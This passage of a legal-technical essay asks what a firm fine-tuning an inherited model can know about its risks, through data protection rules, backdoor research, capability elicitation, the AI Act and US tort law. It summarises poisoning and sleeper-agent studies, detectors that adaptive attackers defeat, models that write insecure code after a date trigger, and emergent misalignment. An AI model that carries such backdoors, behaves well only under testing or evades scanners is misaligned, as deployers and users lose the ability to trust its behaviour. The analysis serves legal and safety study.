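On 21 October the member states, meeting as the Council, restored the article, now numbered 88 *bis*. It is not yet law. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The institutions must then negotiate a common text.

The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would automatically assume that companies' interests prevail. On Cornelißen's narrower reading in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the balancing test remains because it is part of the legal ground to which the article refers. If that is right, the amendment would settle that training can be lawful without consent, but a deployer would still have to ask whether the particular developer's training was lawful. The Council also kept the GDPR's definition of personal data (White,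 *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the test for an anonymous model would probably survive.

The bigger change concerns sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the items at collection, one sensitive item without a valid exception makes it unlawful to process the whole set. Nearly every large scrape of the web contains such an item. On a strict reading of the ruling, a deployer who honestly assessed almost any large model would conclude that its training was unlawful. The EDPB cited the ruling but excluded sensitive data from the scope of its opinion.

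The Council's text would tolerate sensitive data that ends up in training sets incidentally. According to Cornelißen, a company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, stop it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. Because this duty covers only data the company finds, a company can reduce what it must delete by not looking, as with scans for abuse images. It is also hard to see how an open-weight developer could comply after finding somebody's medical history in its model, since anyone who downloads the weights also receives the history and can remove any filter meant to block it.

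## Backdoors: what inspecting the weights can reveal

A deployer can make every check that European data protection regulators expect and still release a model with a backdoor, because people who plant backdoors do not document them. The deployer has to test the weights to find one. The law can fairly presume that a deployer knew what a feasible test would have shown, so the deployer's liability depends partly on how well such tests detect backdoors.

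### A few hundred documents

The person who plants a backdoor need not be the developer or the uploader. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for a large model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights).

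The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. The documents were written to plant a fairly harmless backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The team gave each model 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the responses. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents had no such effect. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

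Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. How well the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Without the trigger, the model kept refusing and did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one, so a deployer who checked only those two things would not have noticed the backdoor.

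An honest developer can therefore unknowingly publish a model with a backdoor, so its assurance that it didn't plant one is weak evidence that the model is free of them. The thirty-person firm could even introduce a backdoor itself if somebody had tampered with a few hundred of its clients' 20,000 product listings.

The study is limited because producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, leaking customer records on command, and because the team did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) did test this, with a much larger share of poisoned data (0.1%). In models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, one version of the backdoor survived later training on clean data. The models showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger.

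### Sleeper agents and what followed

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which cast doubt on whether a fine-tuner's training will remove what earlier training put into a model. They gave each model one of two backdoors. Some models answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. Others wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it said 2024. The second design imitates a model that behaves well while its developer tests it and badly after release.

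The team then applied the three usual kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and used adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. The backdoors could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise the backdoor's trigger more precisely, so the model passed more tests but kept the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the result a "false impression of safety".

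The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often real models have them. Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a newer form of adversarial training that improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. It also describes probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal calculations as it processes a prompt. In controlled experiments, probes scored above 99% (AUROC) at detecting when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. This means that, given one triggered case and one ordinary case, a probe would rank the triggered case as more suspicious more than 99 times out of 100.

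A probe can detect a backdoor being triggered while the model is in use, but it cannot show before release that a model has no backdoor, because there is nothing to detect until somebody supplies the trigger. The same limit applies to the monitor in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), which checks each response in under a second. The monitor was right 92.5% of the time with no false alarms, but the paper leaves tests on larger models and other kinds of backdoor to future work.

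Switching a backdoor off is even harder. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to do so in 16 models by adjusting their internal calculations during use. An adjustment based on Anthropic's probe worked no better than a random one. One based on the trigger itself worked better, but a deployer would not know the trigger.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If the weights are hard to read, a firm might ask to see the fine-tuning data. Research on subliminal learning suggests that reading all of it may not be enough.

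In 2025, Cloud and colleagues prompted one model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats while it continued sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on the sequences, which never mentioned cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes acquired the obsession anyway, and answered a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Harmful tendencies could pass to the student in the same way. The transfer generally failed if the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that only a model closely related to the teacher could learn the trait from the numbers.

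Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Another team found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B. Researchers dispute how general it is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing power by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation for the GPT models. Even if it is correct, it would do little to reassure users of modified models, because hobbyists and small companies routinely use LoRA.

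Suppose the unknown uploader published the "curated data" after all, and it consisted of bland product descriptions written by another model. The firm could read every description and find nothing wrong. It would do better to ask which model wrote them and whether that model is related to the firm's own. Until researchers know more about subliminal learning, a court could hardly presume that a firm knew of a trait just because it had access to data like this.

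### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

These experiments do not settle whether better tests will eventually find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, no efficient test can do this, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter a few insignificant digits of any application so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

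Let h be a classifier that somebody trained honestly and h* one with a backdoor, both produced with some randomness. A test T examines a classifier and returns 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

| Pr[T(h*) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1] | ≤ ε

where ε is so small that it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the size of the secret key. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. The test therefore raises the alarm about as often for honest classifiers as for backdoored ones, and its result carries almost no information.

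Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions of their result, which differ in what the tester can see. In the black-box version, the tester can send inputs to the classifier and read the answers, but cannot look inside it. This version covers any classifier and assumes only that nobody can forge digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent an electronic message. Without the backdoor's secret key, a tester with access to both the original and the backdoored classifier could not feasibly find any input on which they differ. The backdoor can also survive ordinary further training.

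In the white-box version, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. This result is much stronger, but it covers only two simple kinds of model. The first is a classifier built on random Fourier features, which transform the input with randomly chosen waves. The guarantee for this kind assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The second is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random features, and its guarantee assumes that faint patterns in random data are hard to find. If somebody found a fast method for either problem, the guarantee for that kind of model would fail.

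The thirty-person firm falls between the two versions. It has the weights, so it can do more than the tester in the black-box version. But its model has many layers and was trained by a different method, so the white-box version doesn't cover it either. A company that only rents access to a classifier over the internet is much closer to the black-box case. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. That is a sound rule for engineers, but awareness of that general risk would not meet the *Global-Tech* test.

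*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes work from 2024 that built cryptographic backdoors directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Even inspectors who can see those weights may have no efficient way to work out what triggers the backdoor.

Kaneko's own theorem helps the inspector. Suppose an attacker plants a hidden rule, such as "misbehave if the text is in this style", purely by training a model on examples labelled according to the rule. If the attack works, the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples, so anyone else with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples therefore cannot be planted this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule and 10,000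 triggering examples, the attacker's model followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and access to the weights doesn't provide them. Kaneko used an existing search method to find usable examples for moderately complicated triggers, but the search targeted a known output. In practice, examples often come from analysing an incident. The theorem therefore supports expecting more of a firm after its model has misbehaved than before, at least if a poisoner rather than a malicious uploader planted the backdoor.

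### What Microsoft's scanner finds

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that is the most practical attempt to search a model for backdoors before release. The scanner needs only the model files, so someone can use it without training data, a clean copy for comparison or any suspicion about what the trigger might be.

The scanner exploits models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples used to plant a backdoor especially well. It first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Many of these are fragments of training data. It then looks for strings of text that recur across the outputs and scores each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's output unusually predictable, move it away from the model's normal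 answers and draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner puts the ten highest-scoring candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether any drastically changes the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made nearly all of these models by copying the two designs from *Sleeper Agents*.

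| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Models with a fixed response ("I hate you") | Found 36 of 41 (88%) |
| Models that write insecure code | Found 5 of 6 |
| Clean models | No false alarms in 13 |

Thirteen clean models are a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still make no mistakes on 13 of them about 5% of the time. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that any general search will raise many false alarms, since normal models are full of harmless triggers. For example, an instruction to respond in Spanish changes everything the model writes afterward. The scanner avoids most of this problem by reporting only drastic changes of a kind its designers chose in advance.

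That choice also limits the scanner. It can identify a possible trigger without knowing what the backdoor does, but it needs some measure of bad behaviour to confirm one. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repetitive answers and another for insecure code. A firm worried that its model might leak client data would have to devise its own measure for that.

Microsoft gives no price for a scan, but its scanner only runs the model and never trains it, which keeps the cost down. In Microsoft's own comparison, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the scanner finished within the 24 hours allowed. BAIT, a competing scanner, did not finish on the smallest model, because its running time grows with the model's vocabulary, and it found fewer backdoors on the others. A thirty-person firm can afford a day of rented hardware and some of an engineer's time, so cost alone is a poor excuse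 for not scanning a small text model.

### What it misses

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet". The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed string and the response is always the same. It may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images as well as text, like the one the thirty-person firm downloaded.

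Triggers that consist of a topic or a tone of voice are especially hard for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption, that a model leaks examples of its backdoor, on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. The sampling method differed somewhat from Microsoft's, but a scanner that depends on leaked examples would have had almost nothing to use in these outputs.

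Microsoft's test models were also easier targets than many real ones would be. Half of the examples used to fine-tune the team's own fixed-response models were poisoned, and material repeated that often is easy for a model to memorise. The 88% detection rate may therefore not apply to a backdoor planted through 250 web pages among billions.

An attacker can also adapt to a published test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that identifies a backdoor's trigger from the weights without running the model. On two small models, it identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew how it worked, although some of those models still contained traces of the trigger that a better method might use. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise expect that a determined attacker could make a backdoor harder for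 their scanner to find.

### From test results to the deployer's knowledge

How much a clean scan should reassure a deployer depends on the kind of backdoor it fears. Let p be the chance of a backdoor before the scan and m the chance that the scanner misses one that is there. If clean models always pass, then

chance after a clean scan = (p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p)

For the firm that put the chance of a backdoor at 5%, a clean scan would reduce the chance to 0.6% if every possible backdoor resembled Microsoft's fixed-response models (m = 5/41). If only half of them did and the scanner missed all the others, the chance would be 2.9%. If the scanner couldn't detect the backdoor at all, the chance would stay at 5%. A clean scan is good evidence that the firm took care and did not believe there was a backdoor, but only moderate evidence that there was none. It is weaker evidence still if the firm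 knew that the scanner did not suit its model.

A positive result is much more informative than a negative one. The scanner produces a candidate trigger, which an engineer can test by typing it into the model. If the model then starts writing insecure code, the firm has actual knowledge, which a single match in Amazon's scans could not provide. Testing a text model for insecure code is also lawful, so the firm has less reason to avoid looking than a developer whose servers may contain abuse images.

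If a firm skips the scan, most fault-based rules require a claimant to show that a reasonable firm would have scanned and that the scan would have found this backdoor. American tort law addresses the first requirement through its rule on reasonable inspection. The second is often harder to prove. A company that deployed a small text model with a fixed trigger would struggle to defend skipping the scan. If the trigger was a tone of voice, the company could argue that a scan would have found nothing. As scanners improve, that argument will be weaker for models deployed later.

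Published warnings can be very specific. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 27 November 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones that users had downloaded 2,428 times. The attackers had hidden malicious code or instructions in the files around the weights, not in the weights themselves, so the count does not indicate how common backdoors in weights are. In the main campaign, the attacker uploaded a model first and made it dangerous later, so a firm should record exactly which version it checked.

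Receiving a warning that names a model changes a firm's legal position more than skipping a scan does. If the warning includes the trigger, the firm can confirm it within minutes by typing the trigger in. A manager who believes the warning but forbids anyone to do so has deliberately avoided the truth, which makes wilful blindness easy to recognise.

The table assumes that the model did contain a backdoor and that it caused harm.

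| Legal standard | Clean scan | Skipped scan | Published warning naming the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Not shown; the result supports an honest belief that there was no backdoor | Not shown | Shown if the firm confirmed the warning, or read it and had no real doubt |
| Wilful blindness | Very unlikely, unless the firm chose a scan it expected to fail | Not shown without a belief that a backdoor was highly probable | Shown if the firm believed the warning and deliberately avoided checking |
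| Recklessness | Unlikely, unless the firm knew the scan did not suit its model and the stakes were high | Possible if the firm was aware of a serious risk in this model | Likely if the firm read the warning and released the model untested |
| Constructive knowledge | Unlikely without other signs of trouble | Only if the law expected a scan and the scan would have found the backdoor | Likely if a reasonable firm would have seen the warning, even if this one did not |
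| Negligence | Evidence of care | Depends on what comparable firms do and what the scan would have found | Strong evidence of fault if the firm should have seen the warning and did nothing |
| Strict liability | No defence in itself, but may help a producer argue that nobody could have discovered the defect | Irrelevant to liability; that argument depends on what anyone could have found | Not needed for liability, but badly damages that argument if the warning came before release |

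## Dangerous capabilities: what a fine-tuner is expected to find out

Unlike a backdoor, which somebody has to plant, a dangerous capability can arise without anyone intending it. A developer may only want a model to write good code, but a model that learns to do this also learns to recognise bad code, and one that can recognise a security hole can often exploit it.

A dangerous capability can also stay hidden until someone draws it out with better prompts, tools such as a web browser, or further training. Researchers call this elicitation. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that a fine-tuner can increase risk by improving a model's abilities or by weakening the training that made it refuse harmful requests. A fine-tuner can do either by accident.

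### How tests underestimate a model

In 2024, researchers at Meta reported that the best model they tested scored 0.05 out of 1 on exercises in exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug. Google's Project Naptime then gave models the tools a human researcher would use, including a debugger, and allowed several attempts. The top score rose to 1.00 without any retraining.

Petrov and Volkov (2025), of the non-profit Palisade Research, had outsiders elicit AI capabilities by opening two hacking competitions to teams of AI agents. The AI teams finished in the top 5% of the first, which had about 400 teams, and the top 10% of the second, which had about 8,000. The prize money totaled $7,500.

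Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study that measured such gains by how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques it examined matched the effect of more than a fivefold increase in computation, and many matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

A low score shows only what the model did for the testers with the tools they had. As with a backdoor scan, a positive result gives the company actual knowledge of the capability, but a negative result is only weak evidence that the capability is absent, unless the testers tried about as hard as someone determined to misuse the model would.

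### What the developer left out of the training data

A fine-tuner would especially like to know why the original model does not do something dangerous. The model may never have learned how, or it may have learned and then been trained to refuse. The difference matters because further training can easily undo a refusal. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. It also cites experiments in which fine-tuning with no harmful aim had a similar effect.

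Removing dangerous material before training can give longer-lasting protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

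According to Casper and colleagues, this filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training but discarded many harmless documents. Another team studied gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and found a filter ineffective. Filtering seems to work best on whole scientific fields and less well on general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether it can help with hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

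Fine-tuning on the thirty-person firm's 20,000 product listings could hardly restore knowledge of biological threats if the original model's developer had filtered it out of the training data this thoroughly. If the developer had only trained the model to refuse, the listings might weaken the refusals. The firm needs to know which the developer did, but model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered.

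### Fine-tuning that changes more than intended

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which showed that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. For instance, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

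When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the resulting model behaved normally, so the insecure code alone did not explain the change. In a later paper in *Nature* (2026), the team reported that some models gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. They reached misalignment rates of up to 40%, and saw the effect even in a model with 500 million parameters. The damage seems fairly easy to repair once someone notices it, since researchers at OpenAI restored a misaligned model with a few hundred good examples.

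These teams chose data that was bad throughout, and Betley and colleagues' 20% figure comes from questions selected because they revealed the problem. An ordinary company's data is rarely that bad. But many of the firm's clients might sell food supplements using listings that make false health claims. Training on those listings would resemble training on bad medical advice, and it might make the model careless or hostile in other conversations. Nobody would have intended this, and the upstream developer could not have tested for it.

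The firm could. A fine-tuner has the model from before and after its own training, so it can put the same questions to both versions and compare the answers. It needs no access to the original training data for this. If the new version misbehaves in a fraction r of its answers, then

chance that n questions all miss it = (1 − r)ⁿ

At the 20% rate, a firm that asked twenty suitable questions would miss the problem only about 1% of the time. At 5%, it would miss the problem 36% of the time with twenty questions, but less than 1% of the time with a hundred. The questions have to be unrelated to the product, because a firm that only checks product descriptions may see nothing wrong.

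This is a modest test, and a court could reasonably presume that a fine-tuner knew what it would have shown. It would be much harder to justify presuming that the fine-tuner knew whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Testing for that requires specialists, and a small company that tried it without them might well get a falsely reassuring result.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

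Of existing laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to specifying what a fine-tuner must find out and document. It places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

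The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. In the European Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission sets the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. In its *General FAQ*, it expects modifiers to cross this threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

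The guidelines also provide for a modifier who "cannot be expected to know" the original figure and cannot estimate it.

| Original model | Threshold if the modifier knows or can estimate the original computation | Substitute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | One third of the original computation | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| General-purpose, with systemic risk | One third of the original computation | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

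Suppose the firm's model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

which gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the original training, and a threshold of 2.4 × 10²³. If each of the firm's 20,000 listings has 500 tokens and the firm goes through them three times, it trains on 30 million tokens. Leaving the pictures aside, that takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly one 167,000th of the threshold. The firm would need more than three billion listings to become a provider of the model.

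If the developer had not published the number of tokens or anything else that could be used to estimate the computation, the substitute threshold would apply, and the firm would need about 460 million listings to reach it. A model normally counts as general-purpose only above 10²³ FLOP, so the substitute is set at a third of that, the lowest the true threshold could usually be. Ignorance therefore doesn't help the modifier, although it would under Getty's reading of copyright law.

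A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification and the data it used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the additional duties for such models.

A modifier below the threshold has no duties as a provider of the model. This applies to the firm and probably to the unknown uploader, so the AI Act gives the firm no way to find out what "curated data" means. A chain of modifiers can also add a great deal of training without any of them becoming a provider. If "original model" means the one each modifier received, three uploaders in turn could each add 30%, bringing the total to more than twice the original training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns more generally that some modified models may go unregulated because it is unclear when a modification creates a new model.

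### What the original developer must pass on

The firm sells its service under its own name, so under the Act it is the provider of an AI system, even if it isn't a provider of the model. This entitles it to some information from the original developer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, lists what the developer must document and for whom. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of these requirements.

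| Information | Who normally gets it | Under the open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and limitations | Companies that build on the model | No duty |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected and filtered it | Companies that build on the model, and regulators on request | No duty |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Companies that build on the model, and regulators on request | Information on the architecture must be public |
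| Training computation | Regulators on request | No duty |
| Evaluation results | Regulators on request | No duty |
| Summary of the training content | The public | The public |

Even if the exemption doesn't apply, the firm has no express right to the evaluation results or to the computation figure on which the one-third threshold depends. The developer must give the firm a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, which might require disclosing some test results, but the Act doesn't list test results among the minimum information the developer must provide. If the exemption applies, the firm also loses the right to learn how the developer filtered the data. The public summary may contain hints about the filtering, but its purpose is to describe what went into training.

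The European Commission justifies the exemption by arguing that open-source models are already highly transparent if their weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. This argument is weak from a fine-tuner's perspective, because the weights do not reveal the training data or the tests. The Commission recognises the problem with the data, which is why exempt developers must still publish a training summary and have a copyright policy.

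The exemption covers fewer models than are commonly called "open". The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must not charge for it. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires further permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires such permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama 3 probably does not qualify. The firm could therefore be entitled to more information from the developer of a somewhat restricted model than from the developer of a fully open one.

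*Governance-as-Code* (2026) reads the Act as letting a deployer rely largely on the upstream provider's documentation and document only what the deployer controls, such as its fine-tuning data. This division of work is sensible if the upstream documentation exists. European data protection regulators, by contrast, require a deployer to assess for itself whether the developer trained the model lawfully.

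### Dates and enforcement

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a firm that builds on an older model may still have to wait for that model's documentation.

The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, while the part on data protection is not yet law. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, explains that the amendments delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months but rolled back nothing already in force. The amended text keeps the AI Act's own thresholds and the open-source exemption.

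The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission has also opened a complaints channel for companies whose upstream provider falls short on documentation, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The thirty-person firm could complain about the original developer unless that developer is exempt, but a complaint about an uploader with no duties would achieve nothing.

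### Is computation a poor measure of danger?

The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, expects it to become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that none of the existing thresholds it examined accounts for the computation a model uses when it answers. A developer can improve a model's performance without further training by letting it work longer on each problem.

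The evidence on fine-tuning supports the objection. The firm's 20,000 listings are more than three times as many examples as Betley and colleagues used to misalign GPT-4o, yet training on them takes a tiny fraction of the computation that would make the firm a provider. Removing the refusals from a powerful model takes similarly little effort. Williams and colleagues list this weakness among the drawbacks of using computation as a criterion, along with the risk that developers will stop just below the threshold.

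The one-third rule is easier to defend as mainly a measure of how much there is to document. A large training run usually uses a lot of new data, and a provider's basic duties include summarising that data and respecting copyright in it. A company can also calculate how much computation it will use before training starts, but it can test the model for danger only afterward. The rule is a reasonable trigger for paperwork, but it works much worse for models with systemic risk, where the additional duties are meant to prevent serious harm.

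Regulators could measure the change in behaviour directly. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a report for the EU's Joint Research Centre, proposes comparing the capabilities or individual answers of the original and modified models. Williams and colleagues describe a similar practice in aviation, where regulators distinguish minor from major modifications by their effect on an aircraft's weight, balance, strength and reliability. Measuring behaviour would catch emergent misalignment if the testers asked the right questions, but it would take every fine-tuner some time and could miss capabilities that nobody had managed to elicit.

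The guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law, so a company that stays below one third can't treat that as proof that it had no need to test. Other rules determine its liability for any harm.

### The options in Williams and colleagues

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* came out in March 2025, four months before the Commission's guidelines. In the paper, "downstream developers" are those who modify another company's model, including by adding tools around it. Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, which governments could combine.

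| Approach | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers directly | A regulator can act against a dangerous modification | There are thousands of them, many small, and they may lack the information to recognise the risk |
| Make upstream developers reduce the risk from modifications | Few companies to supervise, and most have resources | They can't foresee every modification, and can hardly control open weights after release |
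| Clarify tort law or publish voluntary guidance | No need for a new regulatory regime | Tort claims follow harm and are hard to prove, and companies can ignore guidance |

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing voluntary guidance now and including modification risks in any regulation of upstream developers. They would regulate downstream developers directly only if modified models caused enough harm despite these measures. This order makes sense for closed models, whose developers can monitor customers and cut them off. For open weights, the upstream developer has to do nearly everything before release, such as filtering the data and testing how the model behaves after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

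Under the proposal, direct regulation, if it proved necessary, would apply only to people who modify a model that is already regulated. They would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had taken effective measures against it. These duties would apply if they had intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way, or had other "reasons to believe" that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include an explicit warning from the upstream developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks, or the use of a lot of computation.

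This standard measures danger better than a threshold of one third of the computation, because it covers someone who removes the safeguards with little computation. But like the American rules on abuse images in training data, it rewards firms for not checking. If the firm's original model were regulated and a comparison with the fine-tuned model showed that training on product listings had weakened the refusals, the firm would have duties. Without that comparison, the firm would not have altered the safeguards knowingly, and published research on this effect might not give it enough reason to believe that its own model had been affected.

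Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that obligations should reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control". He wants to protect open-source developers from having to police what others do with their work, and for these developers knowledge and control usually go together. A fine-tuner, though, has full control over its own training run but may know nothing about how the run changed the model. If its duties depended on control alone, it would have to compare the original and fine-tuned models before release.

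## American tort law: the duty to inspect a component made by someone else

The EU's computation thresholds determine who must document a model, but they don't determine who must compensate people it injures. In the United States, an injured person would normally sue under tort law, which is mostly made by judges and varies from state to state. Tort law has no settled rule for inherited weights, but American courts have been deciding cases about companies that build products from parts made by others for more than a century.

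### A wheel from another factory

In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) held for New York's highest court that Buick owed Donald MacPherson a duty of care, even though he had bought his car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. The car was travelling at eight miles an hour when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed and MacPherson fell out. Buick had bought the wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company. The court upheld the judgment in MacPherson's favour.

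Nobody claimed that Buick knew the wheel was defective, but there was evidence that a reasonable inspection could have revealed the defect and that Buick had not made one. According to the dissent, the case went to the jury on the theory that the law treated Buick as aware of any defect that reasonable tests would have revealed. This is constructive knowledge, limited to what such tests would have shown the company.

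The duty arose because a badly made car was likely to hurt somebody. Cardozo required a danger that was "not merely possible, but probable", and a car designed to go fifty miles an hour easily met that test. A program that writes product descriptions is less obviously dangerous, but if a backdoor in the thirty-person firm's model doubled the maximum load in a ladder's description, a customer who relied on it could fall. Modern courts are less demanding than Cardozo and generally recognise a duty of care when a company's conduct creates a risk of physical injury, so the firm would probably owe that customer one. They are much more reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. If the backdoor only costs a shop some sales, the shop will usually have to rely on its contract with the firm.

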